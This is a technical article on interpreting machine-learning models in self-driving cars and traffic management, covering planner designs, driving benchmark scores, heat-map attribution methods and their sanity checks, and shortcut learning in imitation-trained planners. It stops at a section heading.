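# Interpreting machine learning in autonomous vehicles and intelligent transport systems

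## Learned components in vehicles and traffic systems, and what it means to interpret them

Autonomous vehicles and modern traffic management rely on machine learning models, which engineers fit to large collections of examples instead of programming rule by rule. In a vehicle, these models detect other road users, predict where they will go and choose a path. On the road network, they forecast congestion and time the traffic signals. Interpretability is the study of what these models have learned and why they produce a particular output. Most of the models are deep neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why a vehicle braked by reading those numbers. Engineers may see a car stop correctly at a hundred red lights and still not know whether it was responding to the lights.

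### Three ways to place learned models in a vehicle

The modular design splits driving into stages, each of which passes the next a result that a person can read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists the stages as perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, lanes and signs, and localisation fixes the vehicle's own position. Prediction, which some engineers count as part of planning, estimates where other road users will go. The planner then chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

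In *AI Transparency*, Drew Bagnell (2024) of Aurora, a company that builds self-driving trucks, illustrates the benefit of modular design with a truck that fails to move off at a green light. Engineers can check whether the system missed the signal, misjudged its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or planned badly from correct information. They can then repair and retest only the part that failed. Aurora sells this design, so Bagnell's account should be read with some caution, but *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of 84 publications, also concludes that errors are easier to trace in modular systems. Bagnell concedes in a footnote that engineers can see what a perception model detected but not why, just as a driver can say "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain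 why he thought so.

An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving decision, without separately built perception and planning modules. Developers usually start with imitation learning, training the network to reproduce recorded human driving. A person can look at the input camera image and the output path, but the activations in between, the numerical values of the network's internal units, are unlabelled. Some designs expose a little more. *DrivoR*, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), generates trajectory proposals (candidate paths with speeds) in one module and scores them in another, so an engineer can list every candidate and its score, but not what the score was based on, such as the colour of a traffic light. Researchers also build layers of named concepts into planners, or train a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract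 recognisable features from the activations.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, can produce text, and outputs driving actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the best-documented open example. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the models take video from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and optional text commands. They output a written causal explanation of the manoeuvre and a trajectory of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds, and the newer ones also answer questions about the scene. This output is the most readable of the three designs, but also the easiest to over-trust, because a separate component computes the trajectory from the model's internal representation rather than simply carrying out the written explanation. NVIDIA reports that an extra stage of training improved the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%, so the two must have disagreed some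 of the time before that stage.

Language models can also be part of a modular system. The survey *Foundation models for autonomous driving* (Fourati, Jaafar and colleagues, 2026) maps them onto perception, prediction and planning. The three designs are reference points, and products combine them.

### What is on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis use a mixture of this kind. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects, semantic attributes and road elements. One encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a second, a vision-language model, handles rare situations such as a burning vehicle in the road. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer checks. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had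 driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver through December 2025. Waymo had earlier tried a purer end-to-end model, EMMA, which mapped camera data directly to trajectories. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's researchers found that EMMA reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computation, and that it remained a research prototype.

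The other systems with recent company documentation need a human driver to supervise them. Tesla released version 14.3.4 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software in June 2026. The release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list upgrades to the network's vision encoder and to its reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties. According to Teslarati's report on a talk by Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, Tesla has also built tools to make the network interpretable and testable.

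In China, XPENG (2026) announced in March that robotaxis with its VLA 2.0 system had begun testing on public roads. Monika, in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, reported that customers would receive the system that same month. VLA stands for vision-language-action, but XPENG says it removed the intermediate language step to make the system faster. By that description, VLA 2.0 is closer to an end-to-end model and may produce no written reasoning to inspect.

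For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end network with a parallel classical safety system. In its announcement, NVIDIA described the American launch as expected. The published Alpamayo models run in data centres, where they are used to train smaller models. As of August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with those smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

### Learned models on the road network

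Intelligent transport systems use learned models for two main tasks, one of which is traffic forecasting. A forecasting model takes recent speeds or vehicle counts from sensors along the roads and predicts the same quantities for the next few minutes or hours. Many such models represent the network as a graph, with sensors as points and roads as links, so that a jam at one point can raise the predicted delay at another. Interpreting a forecast means identifying which sensors and which past moments produced it.

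A signal control model decides which approach to a junction gets a green light and for how long. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning in a traffic simulator, with a reward for short queues or short waits. An engineer wants to know why the model switched the lights when it did, and whether it has learned to lower the average wait by keeping drivers on a quiet side street waiting.

### One scene, from camera image to chosen path

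Take a car approaching a junction at 20 km/h. The light is red, another car stands waiting about 13 metres ahead, and the lane alongside is empty. (The scene and its numbers are invented; the scoring rule is real.)

The system receives the camera image and the ego status, which includes the vehicle's own speed, acceleration, recent motion and route command. A modular system writes out "signal: red" and "car, stationary, 13 metres". In an end-to-end model, the same information, if it is there at all, is spread across activations. The planner then generates proposals, four in this example, and scores each one. Motional and Aurora both describe planners that work this way. Aurora's system follows the highest-scoring proposal and repeats the whole process many times per second (Bagnell, 2024, *AI Alignment*).

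For the scores, suppose that the planner predicts the components of the extended predictive driver model score, or EPDMS. The score began as part of a planner. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the driving benchmark of that name, took the original version from a rule-based planner that used it to rank its own proposals. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the weights of the extended version, which come to this:

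$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,HC + 2\,LK + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The four factors in front of the fraction measure whether the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. If any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. The fraction averages scores for progress along the route (EP), safe time to collision (TTC), comfort given the preceding motion (HC), lane keeping (LK) and consistency between successive plans (EC).

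| Proposal | Gates | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort, lane and consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently, stop 2 m behind the car | all passed | 0.9 | 1 | all passed | 0.97 |
| Brake late and hard | all passed | 1.0 | 0 | comfort failed | 0.56 |
| Stop far short | all passed | 0.4 | 1 | all passed | 0.81 |
| Pull into the empty lane and cross the line | light failed | 1.0 | 1 | all passed | 0 |

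The gentle stop has the highest score, and the control system carries it out. If the model mistakes the red light for green, the fourth proposal passes its gate, its score rises from 0 to 1.00, and the car drives through the light. An engineer with the table can find the fault in seconds, but if the model outputs only the final trajectory, she can tell only that the car ran a red light.

### What counts as an explanation

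Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish several terms that people tend to use interchangeably. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for an experienced user to follow how the input caused the output. It is explainable if it gives an explanation with its output, though that explanation may not match the actual cause. A decision is justifiable if someone can argue that it was a good one, whatever computation produced it.

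Explanations also differ in origin and scope. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own design, like the scores in the table. A post hoc explanation, such as a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the output, comes from analyzing a model that was not designed to provide one. A local explanation covers one decision ("why did the vehicle stop here?"), while a global explanation covers the whole model ("what makes the vehicle stop in general?"). Local explanations from many scenes support a global one only if those scenes are representative.

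The most important distinction for safety is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

The junction scene shows how an explanation can be convincing but false. The car stops, and the dashboard displays "Stopping for red light", which passengers will accept. But suppose that the training recordings nearly always included a stationary car at a red light, and the planner learned only to stop behind stationary cars. The planner would then be relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. The message would be false, even though the stop was justifiable.

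An engineer can find out by changing the scene. If she removes the waiting car and leaves the light red, a sound planner still stops and the faulty one drives on. She learns little by turning the light green and leaving the waiting car in place, since both planners would stay put. There is also a third possibility: the car was already slowing down, and the planner may have continued the deceleration it received as part of its ego status.

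### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, engineers compare a model's output with a recording. The model never drives, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the situations it creates.

The traditional open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between the predicted positions and those of the recorded driver. Lower is better, but ADE does not account for obstacles. If the recorded driver stopped 2 metres behind the waiting car, a plan could match his positions exactly for two seconds and then run 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 metres too far at the next four half-second steps. Its average error over the eight points would be only 0.63 metres, but it would hit the car. A cautious plan that stops 3 metres early may well have a larger error.

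A model can also score well on this measure by relying on ego status, the vehicle's own motion. Li and colleagues found that a simple network given only the vehicle's speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*.

EPDMS partly fixes this by checking what a plan would lead to. The benchmark computes the score from recorded facts about the scene, whereas a planner at run time can only predict it. No penalty applies if the human driver broke the same rule in the recording, and lane keeping is not checked at intersections (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). On the benchmark's harder test set, the score for each real frame is multiplied by a weighted average of the scores on simulated follow-up scenes, with more weight on scenes closer to the end of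 the plan (*Seeing Is Not Steering*, 2026). The ordinary test set is scored in a single stage, so results from the two sets are not comparable.

The follow-up scenes make the test more like closed-loop driving, but it is still not fully closed-loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop and uses "fully closed-loop" only for simulators such as Bench2Drive, where other traffic reacts to the car.

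To see how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving, Wang and colleagues collected published results for methods with both kinds of score. Across seven methods, displacement error had no significant relation to the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Across eight, the original NAVSIM score, which lacks the traffic-light check, had a much stronger correlation of 0.90. The planner SafeDrive had the best collision and road-area results of the eight and ranked third on NAVSIM, but ranked only fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight methods is a small sample, and only five in their table have both an EPDMS and a driving score. Among those five, SafeDrive has the second-highest EPDMS and the lowest driving score, so the 0.90 correlation can't be assumed to hold for EPDMS.

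Displacement error seems more useful for comparing models within one family. For three successive Alpamayo models, NVIDIA reports errors of 1.22, 0.916 and 0.911 metres (taking the best of six sampled trajectories) and closed-loop scores of 0.73, 1.37 and 1.50 in its own simulator. The models rank in the same order on both measures, though the error margins of the last two closed-loop scores overlap.

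### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A developer wants to know which stage failed and whether a repair will work in other scenes. She needs a faithful explanation, because one that is merely plausible can lead her to fix the wrong part. She has hours or days to investigate and can read activations and score tables.

A safety driver has perhaps a second or two to decide whether to brake at a red light, and needs to know whether the system has detected the light and plans to stop. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest an interface that informs backup drivers of the car's decisions by sound, light or text. A false "Stopping for red light" message is most harmful here because it leads the driver not to brake.

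A safety assessor asks about the system's behaviour across its whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which it is meant to work. She needs global evidence, for instance that the planner responds to red lights by day and at night, with and without a car in front. That evidence can support a safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

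A crash investigator works backwards from one event to establish what the system detected, which options it considered, why it chose the one it did, and whether it would have braked if the scene had been different. The investigator depends on what the vehicle recorded at the time to establish what the system detected. Finding out whether it would have braked in a different scene requires the exact version of the model that was driving, which a software update may since have replaced.

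## Tracing a decision to parts of the input

When the car at the junction brakes, an engineer will usually want to know which part of the camera image made it brake. Attribution methods score each part of the input for its contribution to the output, and engineers often draw the scores over the image as a heat map. These methods need a single number to explain, such as deceleration or steering angle. A planned trajectory is a list of positions, so researchers first reduce it to one number, such as how far the plan moves when the input changes. Different methods compute their scores in different ways, so scores from one method aren't directly comparable with scores from another.

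### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the planned deceleration for an image $x$, the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the deceleration would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes this rate for every pixel. A bright spot on the map means the planned deceleration is sensitive to small changes in those pixels.

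An input can cause a car to brake even when its gradient is zero, which researchers call saturation. Suppose a planner brakes at $3\min(1, 2r)$ m/s², where $r$ is the redness of the traffic light from 0 to 1. Any redness above 0.5 produces the full 3 m/s². When the light is fully red, making it slightly paler would not change the braking, so the gradient is zero, even though the light is the only reason the car is braking.

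Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up the gradients along a path. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for a single pixel is:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a baseline input that represents having nothing to see, often a plain black image. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input fades from the baseline to the real image. In the example, the gradient is 6 until the redness reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 3 and the method attributes all of the braking to the light. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real image and the baseline.

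The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, any pixel that is black in the real image has $x_i - \bar{x}_i = 0$ and scores zero, however much it affects the model's output. For example, the bodywork of a black car would score zero even if it made the planner brake.

Grad-CAM is a related method that marks regions of the image instead of individual pixels. It uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer, whose features form a small grid that still follows the image's layout.

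### Occlusion

An engineer can also cover part of the image with a chosen fill, run the model again and record the change in output as the score for that part and fill. This method, called occlusion, needs no access to the network's internals, and its score is easy to explain.

The fill matters, though, because a grey rectangle in the middle of the road was not in the model's training data, and the model may brake for it. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, avoided this problem by using a generative model to replace each object with plausible background. They removed objects one at a time from 210 front-camera scenes and measured how far the average trajectory of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 moved.

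Their rankings were still unstable. Across three runs with different random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept their exact rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. However, Alpamayo samples its trajectories at random, so some of the changes in rank may be noise that averaging over samples did not remove. Either way, an engineer shouldn't trust a ranking from one run.

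### Shapley values, with a worked example

Occlusion also gives misleading scores when two causes overlap. Suppose a planner brakes at 2 m/s² for a lead car alone, 3 for a red light alone, 3 for both and 0 for neither. In a scene with both, covering the car leaves the braking at 3, so the car scores 0. Covering the light lowers the braking to 2, so the light scores 1. The scores add up to 1, which leaves 2 of the 3 m/s² unexplained.

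Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. With $n$ features, and $\nu(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the value of feature $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big)$$

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the model's output, over all the orders in which the features could be introduced. With two features, there are only two orders.

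| Order of entry | Braking added by the car | Braking added by the light |
|---|---|---|
| Car first, then light | 2 | 1 |
| Light first, then car | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 2 |

The calculation assigns 1 m/s² of the braking to the car and 2 to the light, for the full 3. The car's 1 is the average of what it adds with no red light (2) and what it adds with one (0). It doesn't mean that the vehicle would have braked 1 m/s² less without the car. In this scene the light is red, so removing the car changes nothing. A crash investigator who wants to know what would have happened without the car needs the 0 from the occlusion test.

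Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A scene with 20 objects has over a million combinations of present and absent objects, so in practice engineers sample only some of them. They still have to decide what "absent" means, just as they have to choose a fill for occlusion or a baseline for integrated gradients.

### Do trajectory predictors use other road users?

Developers of trajectory predictors, the models behind the prediction stage, had credited some of these models' accuracy to modelling interactions between road users. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) used Shapley values to check this claim. It attributed the models' prediction error, rather than their output, to the inputs, so a neighbour's score was how much including that neighbour improved the forecast.

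They also chose carefully how to represent a missing input. Many prediction models represent a scene as a graph, with a link from each neighbour to the road user whose path they forecast. Cutting the link removes the neighbour without leaving a grey rectangle in its place. To remove the road user's own past movement, they replaced it with that of a stationary person or vehicle. They then took the score of the most influential neighbour in each scene and averaged these scores over the dataset.

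The neighbours' score was close to zero on two mostly pedestrian datasets and on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. A random road user, copied in from another moment or another scene, scored about the same as the real neighbours. When Makansi and colleagues removed every neighbour from the nuScenes scenes, the average error of a predictor called Trajectron++ stayed at 0.49. The models forecast almost entirely from each road user's own past motion, much as the simple planner in Li and colleagues' study did well from ego status alone.

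The same kind of model could learn interactions when they mattered more for prediction. On recordings of professional basketball, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s average error from 4.86 to 6.62. So the problem seems to lie largely in the traffic datasets, where most people keep moving as they were and a model can ignore everyone else with little loss of accuracy.

A score near zero shows that a model gains nothing from information about neighbouring agents, but Makansi and colleagues warn that this does not mean neighbours have no influence in the real world. A near-zero average could also hide a few scenes in which a neighbour was decisive. Makansi and colleagues tested predictors from around 2020, so current ones need to be tested separately.

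### Two early studies of steering networks

In 2017, two groups built heat maps for networks that steered using images from a front camera, and both checked their maps by changing the image.

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) mapped which parts of an image influence the steering of NVIDIA's PilotNet. The network's five convolutional layers extract features from the image, and three further layers turn these into a steering command. A later version, described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), outputs a trajectory instead. The researchers averaged the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarged the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplied it by that layer's average and repeated this down to the input image. The resulting map highlighted lane markings, the bases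 of cars and, where the road had no markings, parked cars or the grass at the edge.

These are sensible things to steer by, but the procedure doesn't use the last three layers, which compute the steering. A region could therefore have strong activations that don't affect the steering. To test this, Bojarski and colleagues took 200 images, shifted the highlighted regions sideways along with a 30-pixel margin, and measured the median change in steering. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together controlled the steering, but it can't show that each highlighted object did. Some of the effect may also have come from pixels in the margin.

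Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used a network with an attention mechanism, which is part of the model's own computation. The network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before passing them to the steering layers. An attention map displays these weights, so producing it takes almost no extra computation.

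Kim and Canny grouped the areas that the raw attention map weighted highly into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On one dataset 62% of the blobs had no real effect, and on another 58%. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, because most of the recordings showed highway driving in clear daylight and blacking out an area is a crude way to remove it.

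### Why attention weight need not equal influence

According to Kim and Canny, the spurious blobs appear because the attention mechanism has to pass on anything that might matter, such as the bushes at the roadside where signs often stand, and the later layers then identify it. A location with a weight of 0.6 can have no influence if the later layers don't use its features, and the decision can depend on a location with a weight of 0.05 instead.

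Attention weights are also hard to interpret in modern transformer networks because these networks apply attention many times, and each round mixes information between locations. After several rounds, the features stored at a patch of sky may include information about the traffic light beside it, so a high weight on the sky may reflect information about the light. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, likewise warn that attention inside planners with many components may no longer correspond to the visual evidence in the image. Attention maps can still be useful for predicting failures, because that only requires them to change when the model is likely to fail.

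### Recent work on cameras, lidar and bird's-eye views

Yang and colleagues explain the decisions of planners that take six camera images at once. One of these planners, UniAD, first merges the images into a bird's-eye-view grid of features. A map of activity on that grid would not show which camera pixels were responsible, so the researchers alter the pixels and see how the final trajectory changes.

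They split all six images into small patches of similar colour and look for the set of patches $S$ that best explains the planned trajectory $\hat{y}$. Two measures define "best":

$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2$$

The first, sufficiency, is high if the planner produces nearly the same trajectory from these patches alone. The second, necessity, is high if the trajectory changes a lot when they are removed from the full set $V$. In the braking example, the red light is sufficient because it alone makes the planner brake at the full 3 m/s². It is only partly necessary, because without it the planner still brakes at 2 m/s² for the car. The search ranks large groups of patches first and then the patches within each group, which avoids many runs of the planner.

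For vision-language-action models, *TuringPAI* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the planned trajectory across seven camera views. It compares two versions of a model's image encoder on two left turns, one by day and one at night. In the front view, one version's attribution map shows some attribution around a vulnerable road user (such as a pedestrian or cyclist) that is less apparent in the other's. *TuringPAI* suggests only that this "may indicate an additional visual cue", and two example scenes can't support a much stronger claim.

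Lidar produces a cloud of points rather than an image, so a black baseline makes no sense for it. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) uses a baseline in which the points are moved to the sensor's position, computes integrated gradients for each detected object and combines the results into one typical map for cars. The map tends to highlight the left corner of the car for the detector PointPillars and an L-shaped area for SECOND, another detector. An engineer therefore can't assume that a map from one detector explains another, even when both perform the same task.

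In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to interpret with heat maps. They took TCP, an end-to-end model with a single front camera, and added a training term that pushes its internal feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. They drew heat maps with EigenCam, which extracts the dominant pattern in the last layer of the image encoder, and compared them with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. The heat maps covered 6–9% of the boxes' area without the added term and 27–33% with it, depending on the simulated town.

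This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a map that highlighted the whole image would cover every box completely. In both models, only about 1% or 2% of the highlighted area lay on the boxes. The new model's maps also overlapped far more with the road surface, so they seem to have spread over more of the scene. The boxes also mark what a person would consider important, so if a model relied on the wrong cue, a faithful map should score badly.

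Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the strength of the heat map with the steering, and took the new model's positive correlations to indicate that it attends to relevant cues. For one of the two steering outputs, the original model's correlation was stronger, at −0.22 against the new model's +0.12. It isn't clear why a positive correlation should be better if left and right turns have opposite signs.

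The new model drove better in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score rose from 53 to 62 out of 100, and red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, though stop-sign violations increased. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn link the improvement to interpretability, but the extra training term may have improved the driving directly and changed the maps as a side effect.

### Deletion and insertion curves

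A more direct test of a heat map is to change the pixels it ranks highest. In a deletion test, as *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes it, researchers remove pixels from the image, from highest-scoring to lowest, and track the model's output. In an insertion test, they add the pixels to a blank canvas in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should drop sharply early in the deletion test and recover early in the insertion test. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under the curve of the output, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

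In the braking example, deleting the light and then the car reduces the braking from 3 to 2 to 0. Deleting the car first leaves the braking at 3, and deleting the light then reduces it to 0. As fractions of the maximum, the areas are 0.58 and 0.75, so the map that ranks the light first scores better. It also scores better on insertion, with 0.75 against 0.58. The test depends only on the ranking, so a map that assigned 2.9 to the light and 0.1 to the car would score as well as the Shapley values.

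Yang and colleagues compared their search with two other methods on a sample of 1,000 driving scenes. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results, while EAGLE runs the full search without the shortcut of grouping patches. These are the results for UniAD:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
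| EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |

EAGLE and the new search pick patches by how well the planner does with them and how badly it does without them. The two tests measure nearly the same thing, so we should expect both methods to beat random covering. The tests also use the same masking as the methods, so if the planner reacts strangely to masked images, the error will affect both the map and its test.

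### The randomised-weights check

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no fill. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so if an engineer replaces the weights with random numbers and the heat map stays the same, the map can't have been explaining what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps showed no change even when the whole network was random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps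 closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any learning.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After randomisation, the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the outline of the object was still visible when the signs were ignored, as they are in many displays. This happens because the formula multiplies by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. It is a particular danger with road scenes, because people expect a good explanation to show the outlines of cars and lane markings.

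*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the check, showing that its result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both give maps of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. Guided backpropagation passed the check when each picture contained several objects and only one of them determined the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the original tests to detectors, which are closer to what a vehicle uses.

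Some driving heat maps would fail part of the check because of how they are computed. The PilotNet map and EigenCam use only the activations of the image layers, so if an engineer randomised all the later layers, the car would steer at random but the maps would not change. The pixel-shifting test supported the PilotNet map. Without such a test, a map of this kind shows what the image layers respond to, but not whether that response is related to the driving.

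### Where, but not what

Suppose a heat map passes every test and is brightest on the traffic light. The engineer knows that the planner used those pixels, but not what information it took from them. It may have used the colour of the lamp, or it may have learned that cars slow down wherever there is a signal, whatever its colour. Both planners would produce the same map at a red light. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) criticise saliency methods in general for this reason, because they show where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. Motzkus and Bernhard add that a driving decision usually has several causes, while a heat map tends to show only the most prominent.

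Heat maps are even harder to interpret when a decision depends on something being absent. A planner may change lanes because the next lane is empty, but a highlighted patch of bare tarmac could mean "no car here" or "good road surface". Researchers have begun to trace relevance to single features inside the network to recover some of the missing information about what it detected there.

### The case for cheap maps

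Heat maps remain popular despite this, mainly because they are quick and simple. Bojarski and colleagues defended their method on those grounds, since it ran on the test car's computer. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' search takes about 21 minutes per scene for UniAD, so a thousand scenes run one after another would take roughly two weeks. They concede that it can't support real-time monitoring, and suggest trying gradient-based or hybrid methods in future work.

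The best argument for maps that take little compute is that they suggest hypotheses to test. An engineer with thousands of unexplained braking events can't mask every object in every image, but she can skim the maps, notice that an advertising hoarding is often highlighted, and test whether it affects the braking. Kim and Canny's procedure already worked this way. It used attention to select candidate regions, then masked them and discarded those that had no effect. Even if the maps are wrong more than half the time, they are still useful when each check takes little effort.

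This works only for errors that the map shows. Kim and Canny masked the regions that attention had highlighted, so their procedure could rule out a false cause but could not find one outside those regions. An engineer who tests only the highlighted regions will miss a shortcut that relies on another part of the image, so she needs to change some of the unhighlighted regions as well.

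## Changing the scene to find out what a model relies on

An engineer can't change every part of every scene, so it helps to know which shortcuts to suspect. Researchers have found several that planners trained by imitation repeatedly learn. Some rely on the vehicle's own speed or its route guidance, inputs that a heat map of the camera image doesn't show.

### Why imitation learning invites shortcuts

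In imitation learning, a model is scored during training only on how well it predicts what the recorded driver did, so using any cue that predicts the driver's action improves the score, even if the driver never looked at it. Driving recordings contain many such cues, because each action leaves traces in the frames that follow. For example, a car that was braking a tenth of a second ago has slowed down, and its driver is probably still braking.

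Suppose a recording has 100 frames, and in 95 of them the driver's action (accelerate, coast or brake) is the same as in the frame before. A model that always predicts the driver's previous action scores 95%. A model that responds to the traffic light but gets the timing slightly wrong in 8 frames scores 92%. The copying model is wrong in the five frames where the driver changes action, such as pulling away when the light turns green.

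An open-loop test makes these errors look harmless. The recording supplies the driver's real last action at every frame, so a model that copies it is wrong for only one frame each time the driver changes action. In closed loop, the model receives its own last action instead. Once the car has stopped, that action is "brake", so the model keeps braking and the car never pulls away.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A planner can copy its last action even if that action is not among its inputs, because the current speed or a few earlier camera frames reveal it.

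### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two models learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole image, including a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes, while the other receives the image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake only when the lamp is on, so it drives badly on the road despite having more information.

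Imitation learning fits $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the driver takes action $a$ in recorded frames that look like $x$. Good driving depends on what causal statistics writes as $p(a \mid do(x))$, the probability that the driver would take action $a$ if someone set the scene to $x$. In the recordings, the lamp is on only when the driver is braking, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{lamp on})$ is close to 1. If a mechanic wired the lamp to stay on, the driver would ignore it, and $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{lamp on}))$ would be no higher than usual.

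De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the model with the number predicted held-out recordings better but played worse. For driving, they cited another team's results from the game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that also received the car's past positions fitted held-out driving better, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is more reliable.

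To solve this, De Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it learned a policy for every subset. They then ran these policies and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of attempts. But the method needs inputs that separate cleanly into factors, and it has to let bad policies act, which is unacceptable on a road. De Haan and colleagues say they validated it only in simplified settings. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* targets only the previous action and learns from recordings alone, without trial runs.

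More recent work tries to remove the confusion during training. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that builds a dictionary of typical driving contexts. The module follows backdoor adjustment, which estimates a cue's effect within each context and then averages over the contexts. The paper reports better robustness to biased data.

This can only work if the data contain exceptions. If every red light in the recordings has a stationary car in front of it, the effect of the light can't be separated from that of the car using the recordings alone. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) makes this argument in general form, and therefore uses knowledge from outside the data. Its method flags any element of the scene that a trained planner relies on heavily but that is physically irrelevant to the manoeuvre.

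### Cars that stop and do not restart

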